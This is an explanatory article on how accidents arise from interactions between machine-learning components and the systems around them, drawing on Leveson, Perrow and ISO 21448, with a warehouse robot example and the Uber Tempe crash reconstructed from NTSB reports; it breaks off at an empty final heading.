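# Unsafe interactions between machine-learning components and the systems around them: how accidents arise in complex operation

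## What a machine-learning component is and what counts as an accident

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing rules for it. To build a program that tells people from pallets in photographs, they collect thousands of photographs in which someone has marked the people. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output agrees closely enough with the marks. Engineers now use such models in cars, medical imaging, aircraft electronics and mobile robots. A model that forms part of a larger system is called a machine-learning (ML) component.

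A machine-learning (ML) model outputs a label, a number or a piece of text, and this causes harm only through what the rest of the system or its users then do, as when a car fails to brake or a doctor follows a wrong suggestion. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with ML components, therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, which can't be established by studying the model alone. For the same reason, the study of accidents involving ML components draws on safety engineering, a discipline that grew out of military aviation and missile defence after the Second World War.

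### Systems, hazards and accidents

A component is any part with a job of its own, such as a sensor, a program, a valve, or a person with a task in the operation. A system is a set of components that act together towards some goal. Where a system ends is a choice. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, recommends drawing the boundary around everything the designers have some control over. For a chemical plant, the tanks and valves are inside the boundary, and the wind and the nearby town are outside it. The operating environment is everything outside the boundary that a deployed system acts in and depends on, including people and systems that others run. This environment changes over time. People may move close to a plant built in open country, for example, because land near a smelly plant is cheap.

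An accident is an unplanned event that ends in a loss, and authors disagree about which losses count. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. The textbook chapter adds stress, financial loss and social polarisation. Leveson lets the system's stakeholders decide, and in one of her examples a space probe has an accident when it fails to collect its scientific data. For ML systems, a workable middle course is to count death, injury, damage, and loss of data or service. Under a narrower definition, a program that wipes a company's records would not have caused an accident. If polarisation also counted, nearly every news feed would probably be causing accidents.

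A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident when conditions around it are unfavourable. Leveson applies the term to an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, not to the mountain itself as people in aviation often do, because a designer can do something about how close the aircraft flies. She rejects the looser definition, "anything that could lead to an accident", because every aircraft in the air would be in a hazardous state, and the designer of an air traffic control system can't keep planes on the ground. For air traffic control, the useful hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Whether they collide depends on visibility, weather and how alert the pilots are.

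Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. When it does not, it has failed. Safety is freedom from accidents. Since no system is free of risk, the National Academies committee uses a practical definition, under which a system is safe when its risk, the combined frequency and severity of harm, stays below what society will tolerate. That level depends on how the system is used. For example, people tolerate more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

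A reliable component can still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door that opens whenever someone requests it. In a building this is a safety feature, because people must be able to get out if there is a fire. On a train the same door would be just as reliable, but it would open on request between stations, with the train at full speed. The specification is wrong for a train, but nobody could learn that by testing the door on its own.

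Extra reliability can do harm. A gas tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. A cheaper tank with a relief valve may be safer.

### What is different about a learned part

Ordinary software development starts from a written statement of what each part must do. According to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every possible camera image, so this specification always has gaps, and engineers rely on the model to fill them sensibly by interpolating between the examples. Engineers can't write out the missing requirements either, because it is unclear how to state, in terms of pixels, that a picture contains a car.

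Some partial requirements do have a formal statement. The best known is robustness. For a model *f*, a measure of distance *d* between inputs, and a small tolerance ε, it requires for all inputs *x* and *x′* that

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Nearly identical inputs should get the same answer. A model can meet this requirement and still give the wrong answer for both inputs. No useful model meets it everywhere, because the answer has to change somewhere. If a model detects people in pictures, for example, two nearly identical pictures will lie on either side of the line between "person" and "no person".

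Without a specification, it is hard to say what counts as a "failure". Leveson points out that nothing can fail where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement. For a person detector, the closest thing to a requirement is usually an accuracy target, such as finding 99 percent of people. A detector that misses one person in a hundred meets that target, so whether the miss is a failure depends on how somebody worded the target, which is an awkward basis for classifying an accident.

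When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them. A large neural network computes its answers from millions or billions of fitted numbers, so there is no line to correct, and engineers rely on an error rate instead. The National Academies committee describes a 5 percent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and compares it with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet figure counts wrong labels on single photographs, while a robot's camera takes many pictures of the same person. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, so it would remain large even after a substantial correction.

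The many pictures help less than one might hope because a detector's misses are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses a person in 5 percent of pictures would miss ten times in a row only about once in ten trillion attempts. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, contrasts the steel axles of a train, which break more or less independently, with an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A trained model mostly gives the same answer to the same input, and models with the same training data tend to make the same mistakes. A second look, or a second copy of the model, may therefore add very little. Conventional bugs are no more random, but a programmer who finds one can remove it.

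Machine-learning components tend to make more errors on cases that were sparse in their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data in a component's training set and the data it receives in operation. The training set may leave out conditions that occur in use, as when a model is trained on clear images of stop signs and then has to recognise them in harsh weather. Real examples of dangerous situations are scarce, so engineers may train the model in a simulation that differs from the real world. Less obviously, training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for veterans.

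The component's output may give no sign that any of this has happened, since a model can be highly confident and wrong. Engineers can add a novelty detector, which compares each input with the kinds of input in the model's training data. But a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If a new object differs from the old ones in a way that never varied during training, the network may not register the difference.

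Engineers usually respond to shift by retraining, so they replace ML components often. Where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, this work has no natural end, because each time someone has to notice the new thing, collect examples of it, retrain the perception model and adjust the path planning. The new component has the same name and connections as the old one but may make errors in different situations, so test results from the previous version only partly apply.

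Sources disagree about how to handle such a component. The National Academies committee finds that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards and calls for redesigned ones that hold a verified level of accuracy throughout their intended operating conditions. The textbook chapters instead recommend treating every model as an unreliable part and building the system so that its mistakes do no damage. The second approach looks better for now, partly because the committee itself thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot match conventional failure rates. But it makes safety depend on the other parts of the system, which can prevent damage only if the connections between them are sound.

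### A warehouse robot

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous system as one that repeatedly senses its surroundings, builds a more abstract description of them, decides what to do and acts. For example, a wheeled robot might carry crates through a warehouse where people also work. Its parts follow the same order. The person detector and tracker are ML components, and the planner and brake controller are conventional code.

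| Part | What it receives | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Camera pictures, several per second | To the tracker: a box around each person found, with a confidence score |
| Laser scanner (the second sensor) | Reflected laser light | To the tracker and the brake controller: the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, without labels |
| Tracker | Boxes and distances | To the planner: each object's position and velocity, and where it will probably be over the next few seconds |
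| Route planner | The tracker's list, a map, the current job | To the brake controller: a path and a target speed. To the operator: a request for help when no path is free |
| Brake controller | Target speed, scanner distances, wheel speed | To the brakes: how hard to press |
| Remote operator | Live video and the planner's request | To the planner: permission to go on, or a different path |

The camera picture goes only to the detector and, as video, to the operator. The tracker works from the detector's boxes. If the detector finds nobody, it sends an empty list, whether the aisle is clear or the detector has missed someone.

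The robot's operating environment includes the workers, the forklifts, the lighting, the state of the floor, the wireless network that carries the video, and the ordering software, run by another firm, that assigns jobs. Moving the robot elsewhere would change its hazards even if every part of it stayed the same. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot that might work in a retirement home or a factory.

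The accident to avoid is a collision with a person. The hazard is a person in the robot's path who is nearer than its stopping distance. With speed *v*, a delay *t* between the person's appearance and the first braking, and deceleration *a*, that distance is

d = v·t + v² / 2a

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 1 metre before the brakes engage and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the delay doubles, it needs 3. The delay is the sum of the times that the detector, tracker, planner and brake controller take, so each could be comfortably within its own specification while the total is too long for a busy aisle.

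### Failure modes and fault trees

Engineers had methods for finding hazards in advance long before robots used neural networks. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences of each failure. For example, a dirty scanner window could make the measured distances too long, so that the brakes act late. Fault tree analysis starts from the hazard and works back to its causes. The analyst puts the hazard, such as "person within stopping distance", at the top of the tree and the events that could cause it below, joined by "or" where one is enough and by "and" where several must happen together. One branch might be "brakes fail" and another "detector misses the person and scanner misses the person". If the probability of each event is known, the analyst can calculate the probability of the hazard. For example, if each sensor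 misses one person in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million.

The shared assumption is that accidents begin when a part fails. The *STPA Primer* traces this assumption to reliability theory, the foundation of the traditional techniques, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) notes that the chain-of-events model behind them often treats the cause as random. Leveson finds that any analysis that divides a system into pieces also assumes that the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together, and that their interactions are simple enough to consider separately from the pieces. This is often close enough to true for pumps and valves. The one-in-a-million figure for the robot is already doubtful, because a worker in black overalls at the end of a dim aisle is hard to pick out in a camera image and also reflects little laser light,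 so the two sensors tend to miss the worker at the same time.

The older methods are still useful. McDermid and colleagues allow for FMEA in their procedure for autonomous systems, where the analyst must also deal with misclassified and undetected objects. *Safety* recommends asking, for every model in a product, how its prediction could be wrong and what hazard might follow. But an analyst who starts from failures has no obvious place to record an accident in which nothing failed. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a method that covers those accidents too.

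## Accidents in which every component works as specified

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson divides accidents into two types. A component-failure accident happens when one or more parts fail to meet their specifications, sometimes with one failure causing the next. A component-interaction accident arises from how the parts affect each other, and can happen even when every part meets its specification. Analysts usually treat component failures as random events, which stronger or spare parts can guard against. Interaction accidents come from errors in the design of the whole system, which spare parts do not fix.

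### A reactor in England

The standard example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. Trevor Kletz described it in 1982, and Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) works through it. The reactor made its product in batches, and a water-cooled condenser removed the heat from the reaction. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to the condenser. It also received signals about faults elsewhere in the plant. The programmers had been told to make it respond to any such fault by leaving every controlled variable as it was and sounding an alarm.

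1. The computer added catalyst to the reactor.
2. It began to increase the flow of cooling water, which was still low.
3. A signal arrived that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water stayed at its low rate.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents of the reactor went into the atmosphere.

Leaving everything alone is a sensible response when a plant is running steadily. In this plant, it would also have been harmless before the catalyst was added or after the water reached full flow. It was dangerous only between those two points, when the reaction was already producing heat and the cooling had not caught up. If the gearbox really was short of oil, one part of the plant was faulty, but that fault did not heat the reactor. A more reliable computer would have held the water at the same low rate.

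### Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's other main example is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost on 3 December 1999. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground and triggered the shutdown of the descent engines. Engineers knew that the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the software probably began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres and shut down the engines at once, and the lander fell and hit the surface at 22 metres per second. In Leveson's reading, the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other.

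The cause of the loss is uncertain. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown. But the lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* also lists six other plausible causes. It is also unclear whether the software met its requirements. According to the magazine Dr. Dobb's, the requirements included an instruction to ignore the false signals but did not describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) mentions only that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check on immunity to such signals. If Dr. Dobb's is right, the software broke a requirement, though a vague one, and the loss was at least partly a component failure.

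After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the upcoming landing, which included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its testing left them unconcerned about it. The analysts had therefore identified the interaction using the older method, but they dismissed it because they misunderstood the software.

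### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued earlier that some accidents of this general kind are beyond prevention. He developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he means that the accident is an inescapable property of the system, even if it is very rare. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contains most of the argument:

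1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures, supplies and operators.
2. Some systems have interactive complexity. Small failures in them can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand, and such combinations can defeat the safeguards.
3. Some of these systems also have tight coupling, which means so little slack in time or resources that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene.
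4. More safeguards will not solve the problem, because, as Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, argues, they add to the complexity and may create new kinds of accident.

A system with both properties will therefore have such an accident eventually. Perrow concludes that where one accident could kill hundreds of people, society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply or redesign it.

His model case is Three Mile Island, where more than half of the reactor core melted after four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them on its own. But the instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

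Perrow's argument relies more than it needs to on the fact that every part can fail. He defines a system accident as an unforeseen interaction of failures. The English reactor would hardly qualify, since at most one thing in it had gone wrong. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts that have not failed can also interact unsafely, so even perfect parts would not remove the problem.

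Some interactions will plausibly surprise everyone, too, but the resulting accidents may still be preventable. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which save passengers whatever made the ship sink. Similarly, a separate device that opened the cooling-water valve whenever the reactor got too hot would have dealt with the low-oil signal and many other causes that nobody had listed.

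Coupling is partly a matter of choice. Perrow reports that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would make each other fail. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought.

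The claim about safeguards is well supported when the safeguard is a duplicate or an added protective device. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in which every software problem during flight tests came from the system that managed the duplication. But as Dulac and colleagues reply, duplication is only one way to make a system safer and among the least effective. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly, without making the system more complex. This seems to me the weakest point in Perrow's case, though he could answer that simpler designs are usually less efficient and that companies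 resist them for that reason.

"Inevitable" also says little without a rate. If a system has a probability *p* of an accident in each year, independent of other years, the probability of at least one accident in *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For any *p* above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *n* grows. A hundred plants accumulate a thousand years of operation in a decade. If *p* is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one accident in that decade is about 63 percent. If *p* is one in a million, it is about 0.1 percent. Perrow's conclusion holds in both cases, but only the first would be a strong reason to close the plants.

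### Three objections to the theory

Critics complain that it is unclear which systems the theory covers. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, finds that its concepts are ill-defined, that it applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow placed industries on a chart of interactive complexity and coupling, with nuclear plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems and universities among the complex, loosely coupled ones. The two properties may not be separate, since Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. In reply to critics, Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker (1999) that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and, he says, supports the theory. That work shows that the properties can be measured in one industry, but similar work elsewhere would be needed to show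 that the measures predict accidents in general.

Another objection is that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credit the good records to making safety a shared priority, constantly learning from mistakes, and building in extensive redundancy. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who count this work and Perrow's as the two prominent sociological schools on safety, answer that the well-run systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves reported that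 staff knew almost everything technical about their work.

This reply is convincing about carriers, but if people reclassify a system as loosely coupled because it has a good safety record, no record could count against the theory. For example, Perrow lists air transport, including traffic control, among the complex and tightly coupled systems to which his theory applies, while writers who dispute his critics use traffic control as a model of loose coupling. Only a classification made before looking at the accidents can settle the matter.

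The same difficulty leads to the complaint that the theory explains accidents only after they happen. Perrow makes this complaint about official investigations. He says they find conditions A and B at the site and blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. His own theory needs the same comparison. In its favour, he does not apply it to every disaster. He holds that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. But the cases he excludes include several of the worst accidents of the time.

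### Is every interaction accident a requirements error?

A sceptic could argue that the English reactor did have a faulty component, because the instruction to leave everything alone was a bad software requirement and a better one would have prevented the accident. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson likewise attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements. The software may meet its requirements and still do something unsafe, the requirements may omit something needed for safety, or the software may do something unsafe beyond what they specify. Another way to keep the idea of a faulty part is to define "part" more broadly. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation example, treats the interface between two parts as a part itself.

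After an accident, someone can nearly always write a requirement for one component that would have prevented it, but there are usually several such requirements. At the reactor, the programmers could have exempted the cooling water from the rule. The designers could have had the water at full flow before any catalyst went in, or added a separate temperature control. Any of these changes would have worked, so the error doesn't belong to a single component. The plant lacked a system-wide safety constraint requiring cooling to keep pace with the heat of the reaction. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of such constraints.

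The two types also differ in where an engineer must look before an accident. The reactor's software would have passed a test against its requirements. In JPL's assessment of the Mars lander, the board similarly judged the tests of leg deployment adequate, but not the test of the touchdown sensing system, which did not reveal how the system would respond to a false signal from the legs. The objection is right about how to repair an interaction error, but it is little help in finding one.

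### Components without a full specification

The distinction depends on specifications, and ML components don't have complete ones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certifying systems that contain such components.

Suppose the warehouse robot hits a worker in black overalls in a dim aisle because its detector missed the worker. Whether this is a component failure or an interaction accident depends on how the detector's accuracy target is worded. If the target allows some misses, nearly any accident that starts with a wrong ML output can count as an interaction accident, whereas a target that allows none makes every such accident a component failure.

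The car industry has a vocabulary that avoids this choice. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a camera's range in fog. Either can lead to hazardous behaviour in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. In these terms, the reactor had an insufficient specification and the low-oil signal was the triggering condition.

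Applied to the robot, the vocabulary separates three cases that "failed" and "did not fail" run together.

| What happens | Example in the warehouse | Closest term in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| A part breaks a stated requirement | The brake controller applies half the force it should | Malfunction |
| A part gives a wrong output that its accuracy target allows | The detector misses the worker in black | Performance insufficiency |
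| Each part's behaviour is acceptable alone, and the combination is hazardous | Each part uses its full time allowance, and the robot needs 3 metres to stop where it has 2 | Insufficiency of specification |

The distinction between the last two rows is less clear for an ML component than for a conventional one. If a detector's training examples serve as its specification and include nobody in black overalls, its specification and its performance are insufficient for the same reason. The standard's terms also do not distinguish an insufficiency within one part from one in the connections between parts. To tell them apart, an investigator still has to ask whether a correct output from the component would have prevented the accident, and whether a different connection would have prevented it with the output unchanged. For the worker in black, both answers may be yes. A better detector would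 have found the worker, and a planner that slows the robot down in dim aisles might have prevented the accident even with the existing detector.

### How often each type occurs

Perrow and Leveson appear to disagree about how common system accidents are, but both could be right because their claims cover different accidents. Perrow calls system accidents rare and component-failure accidents vastly more frequent, while Leveson states that most software-related accidents have been system accidents. Neither gives a count. Perrow considers all technologies but counts only unforeseen combinations of failures as system accidents. Leveson considers only accidents that involve software, and she includes those in which the software did exactly what its engineers intended.

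The choice of cause within a single accident matters just as much. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between these events, including the crew's failure to check the entry, different codes for the same beacon on the charts and in the computer, a display that did not warn the pilot, and gaps in the airline's training. Each is enough to explain the sequence. A table with one cause per accident could therefore list the crash under human error, component design or interaction without misreporting any fact. Leveson is also skeptical of the common finding that operator error causes 70 to 80 percent of accidents, because everyday practice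 departs from written rules so often that investigators can easily find someone who broke one.

Counts for ML systems have the same weakness. The best-known early count covers disengagements, in which an automated test car hands control back to its driver or the driver takes over. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements that manufacturers reported to California between 2014 and 2017, and attributed 64 percent primarily to the ML-based systems for perception and for decision and control. The data describe test cars from nearly a decade ago, and most disengagements are not accidents. The figure also doesn't show what share of disengagements involved interactions between subsystems, because the primary cause is assigned to one subsystem even when its error did harm only because of how another subsystem responded to it.

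A more useful count would record, for every accident, whether a correct output from the ML component would have prevented it and whether a change elsewhere in the system would have prevented it even with the same output. The two groups of accidents would overlap, so their percentages could add up to well over 100. A manufacturer could still learn how many of its accidents it could have prevented without a better model.

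## How uncertainty passes from one component to the next

A learned component produces estimates that another part of the system must act on. How safely that part acts depends partly on how much information it receives about the uncertainty in those estimates.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance. A worker behind a shelf in the warehouse may step out or stay put, and no amount of training data would let the robot predict which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned. If the training set contained hardly anyone in black overalls, the detector will be unreliable on such people, and more photographs of them would help. Which kind applies depends partly on the equipment, because a camera above the shelves would let the robot measure where the hidden worker is going.

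The right output can also be unclear. A photograph of a worker pushing a trolley shows both a person and a trolley, and two people labelling it for training may disagree about which to mark. Or they may agree on the label but disagree about the hazard, such as whether someone behind a glass door is in the robot's way. More photographs won't settle either question, because someone has to decide what counts as the right answer.

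A detector usually expresses all its uncertainty as one confidence score. A score of 0.6 for "person" could come from a blurred picture, unfamiliar clothing, or a person half hidden by a trolley. Another picture may clear up the blur. If the object is unfamiliar, the system should keep its distance or ask the remote operator, and if the object is ambiguous because it is partly hidden, the system should take a path that is safe under either label. The planner can't select the appropriate response from the score alone.

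### What the next component receives

Often the planner receives no probability at all. Suppose the robot's makers extend its detector to pallets and forklifts. For an object beside the path, the detector computes probabilities of 45 percent for a person, 40 for a pallet and 15 for a forklift, and sends the tracker only the most probable label, "person". In the next image the figures are 41, 44 and 15, so the label changes to "pallet". The probabilities have hardly changed, but the tracker now records an object that can't walk instead of one that can. It then sends the planner a position and a velocity of zero, without any score, so the planner can't distinguish an object that is 44 percent likely to be a pallet from one that is 99 percent likely to be.

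The most probable label isn't what the planner needs. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person who might step out, and suppose that passing a person at full speed is on average *C* times as bad as slowing down for a pallet. Slowing down is then the better choice when

pC > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + C)

If *C* is 1,000, the robot should slow down for anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a person. Here the chance is 41 percent, but the planner receives only the label "pallet".

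Engineers have reasons for dropping the scores. A planner with simpler inputs is easier to test, and a robot that slowed down at every 0.1 percent probability would get little work done. The scores may also be wrong, but some improvements don't depend on their accuracy. The tracker could also send the second most probable label, or keep treating an object as a person for a few seconds after the label changes. Without such measures, the planner's process model, its internal picture of the surroundings, treats a guess as a fact.

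### Detectors that miss the same people

A common remedy for a fallible detector is a second one. Suppose each detector misses a fraction *p* of people, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same people. The covariance of the misses is the rate at which both miss, minus p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). Since correlation is the covariance divided by the variance,

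P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If *p* is 1 percent and the detectors miss people independently, both miss 0.01 percent of people. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 0.31 percent, or 31 times as many. When the first detector misses someone, the second also misses them 31 percent of the time. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few tests would detect, doubles the share of people both miss.

The detectors' misses can have a correlation of 0.3 without any connection between the detectors. Suppose 2 percent of encounters involve dark clothing in a dim aisle. Each detector misses 39 percent of people there and 0.22 percent elsewhere, and within each setting the misses are independent. Each detector still misses 1 percent overall, but the correlation is about 0.3 because nearly all the joint misses happen in the dim aisles. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would leave about 0.12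 percent of people undetected, compared with one in a million if the misses were independent across all encounters. Slowing the robot down in dim aisles, or lighting them, would probably do more good than adding the third detector.

The makers could test the pair directly, but they would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss, in the same mix of conditions as daily operation, to show with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.01 percent.

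### Hazard contribution modes

Both detectors in that example make errors, but a correct output can also create a hazard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines a hazard contribution mode as a way in which a learned component's output can lead to a hazardous state of the wider system. The paper sorts these modes by whether the output is accurate and whether developers could expect it from the requirements and from validation, the tests of the model before deployment. An output is accurate if it is close enough to a reference, which may be the true answer or the best action according to the training objective.

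| Mode | Example given by Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves the lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An unmanned aircraft avoids a head-on collision by turning left, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right |
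| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Unlike a failure mode, a hazard contribution mode is hazardous by definition, and it can occur even when the output meets the requirement. Suppose the robot's distance estimates count as accurate within 10 centimetres, and the requirement allows errors of up to 30. If the planner leaves a margin of only 5 centimetres, an estimate that is 8 centimetres too long is hazardous even though it counts as accurate. An estimate that is 40 centimetres too short breaks the requirement but only makes the robot stop early. Smith and colleagues therefore want analysts to use hazard contribution modes alongside failure mode and effects analysis, rather than replace it. They expect prevention during development to deal with much of the expected behaviour, while unexpected outputs need more detection and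 recovery in operation.

If someone shortens the planner's margin from 50 centimetres to 5, some of the detector's harmless outputs become hazardous without any change to the detector. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on other components, but they leave that analysis out of their scheme. Whether an output is accurate can also be debatable. One could equally call the distance to an obsolete lane marking an error, because it is the distance to the wrong line.

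### Labels that change too often

The worker with the trolley shows how a sequence of correct labels can be dangerous. Suppose the tracker needs five consecutive frames with the same label to estimate an object's motion, and starts again whenever the label changes. The detector alternates between "person" and "trolley" every four frames. It detects the worker in every frame, and each label is defensible, but the tracker never estimates the worker's motion, so the planner treats the worker as standing still.

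Suppose the robot is 8 metres from the crossing point and moving at 2 metres per second, and the worker, walking at 1.2 metres per second, will reach the same point at the same time, four seconds from now. With a steady label, the tracker would have an estimate after half a second, when the robot still had 7 metres to go. Without a steady label, the planner reacts only when the worker enters the strip of floor that the robot will cover. If that strip extends half a metre either side of its centre line, the robot is then about 0.8 metres from the crossing point and needs 2 metres to stop.

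A test that scores frames one at a time can't detect this problem, because the tracker depends on the order of the frames and the test result doesn't. If a change had come every six frames instead of every four, the tracker would have had an estimate in two frames out of six, and the planner could have kept the last estimate in between.

### The Tempe crash

A similar problem contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with several lanes, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which used radar, cameras and a laser scanner (lidar). A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled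 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, the software predicted an object's movement from its recorded positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

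| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object, without a history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new label means no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The label has lasted, so there is some history |
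| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | Each change removes the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The new label means no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The label has lasted |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second pause begins |
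| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | – | – | The operator brakes |

Two design faults produced these predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as stationary. When the label stayed the same, the prediction was still wrong because the software expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along the lane. Even "bicycle", which was nearly right for a woman pushing one, led to this mistake. Keeping the earlier positions would therefore have corrected only part of the problem. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to include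 crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

It is less clear why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The factual part of the NTSB report attributes this to the missing crosswalk. The report's analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they meant to cross outside a crosswalk. The second account fits the described design better, though it leaves the wrong labels largely unexplained. Even the right label might not have been enough, because away from a crosswalk the software could predict a pedestrian's path only from her observed speed, and only while the label stayed the same.

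### The pause and the disabled brakes

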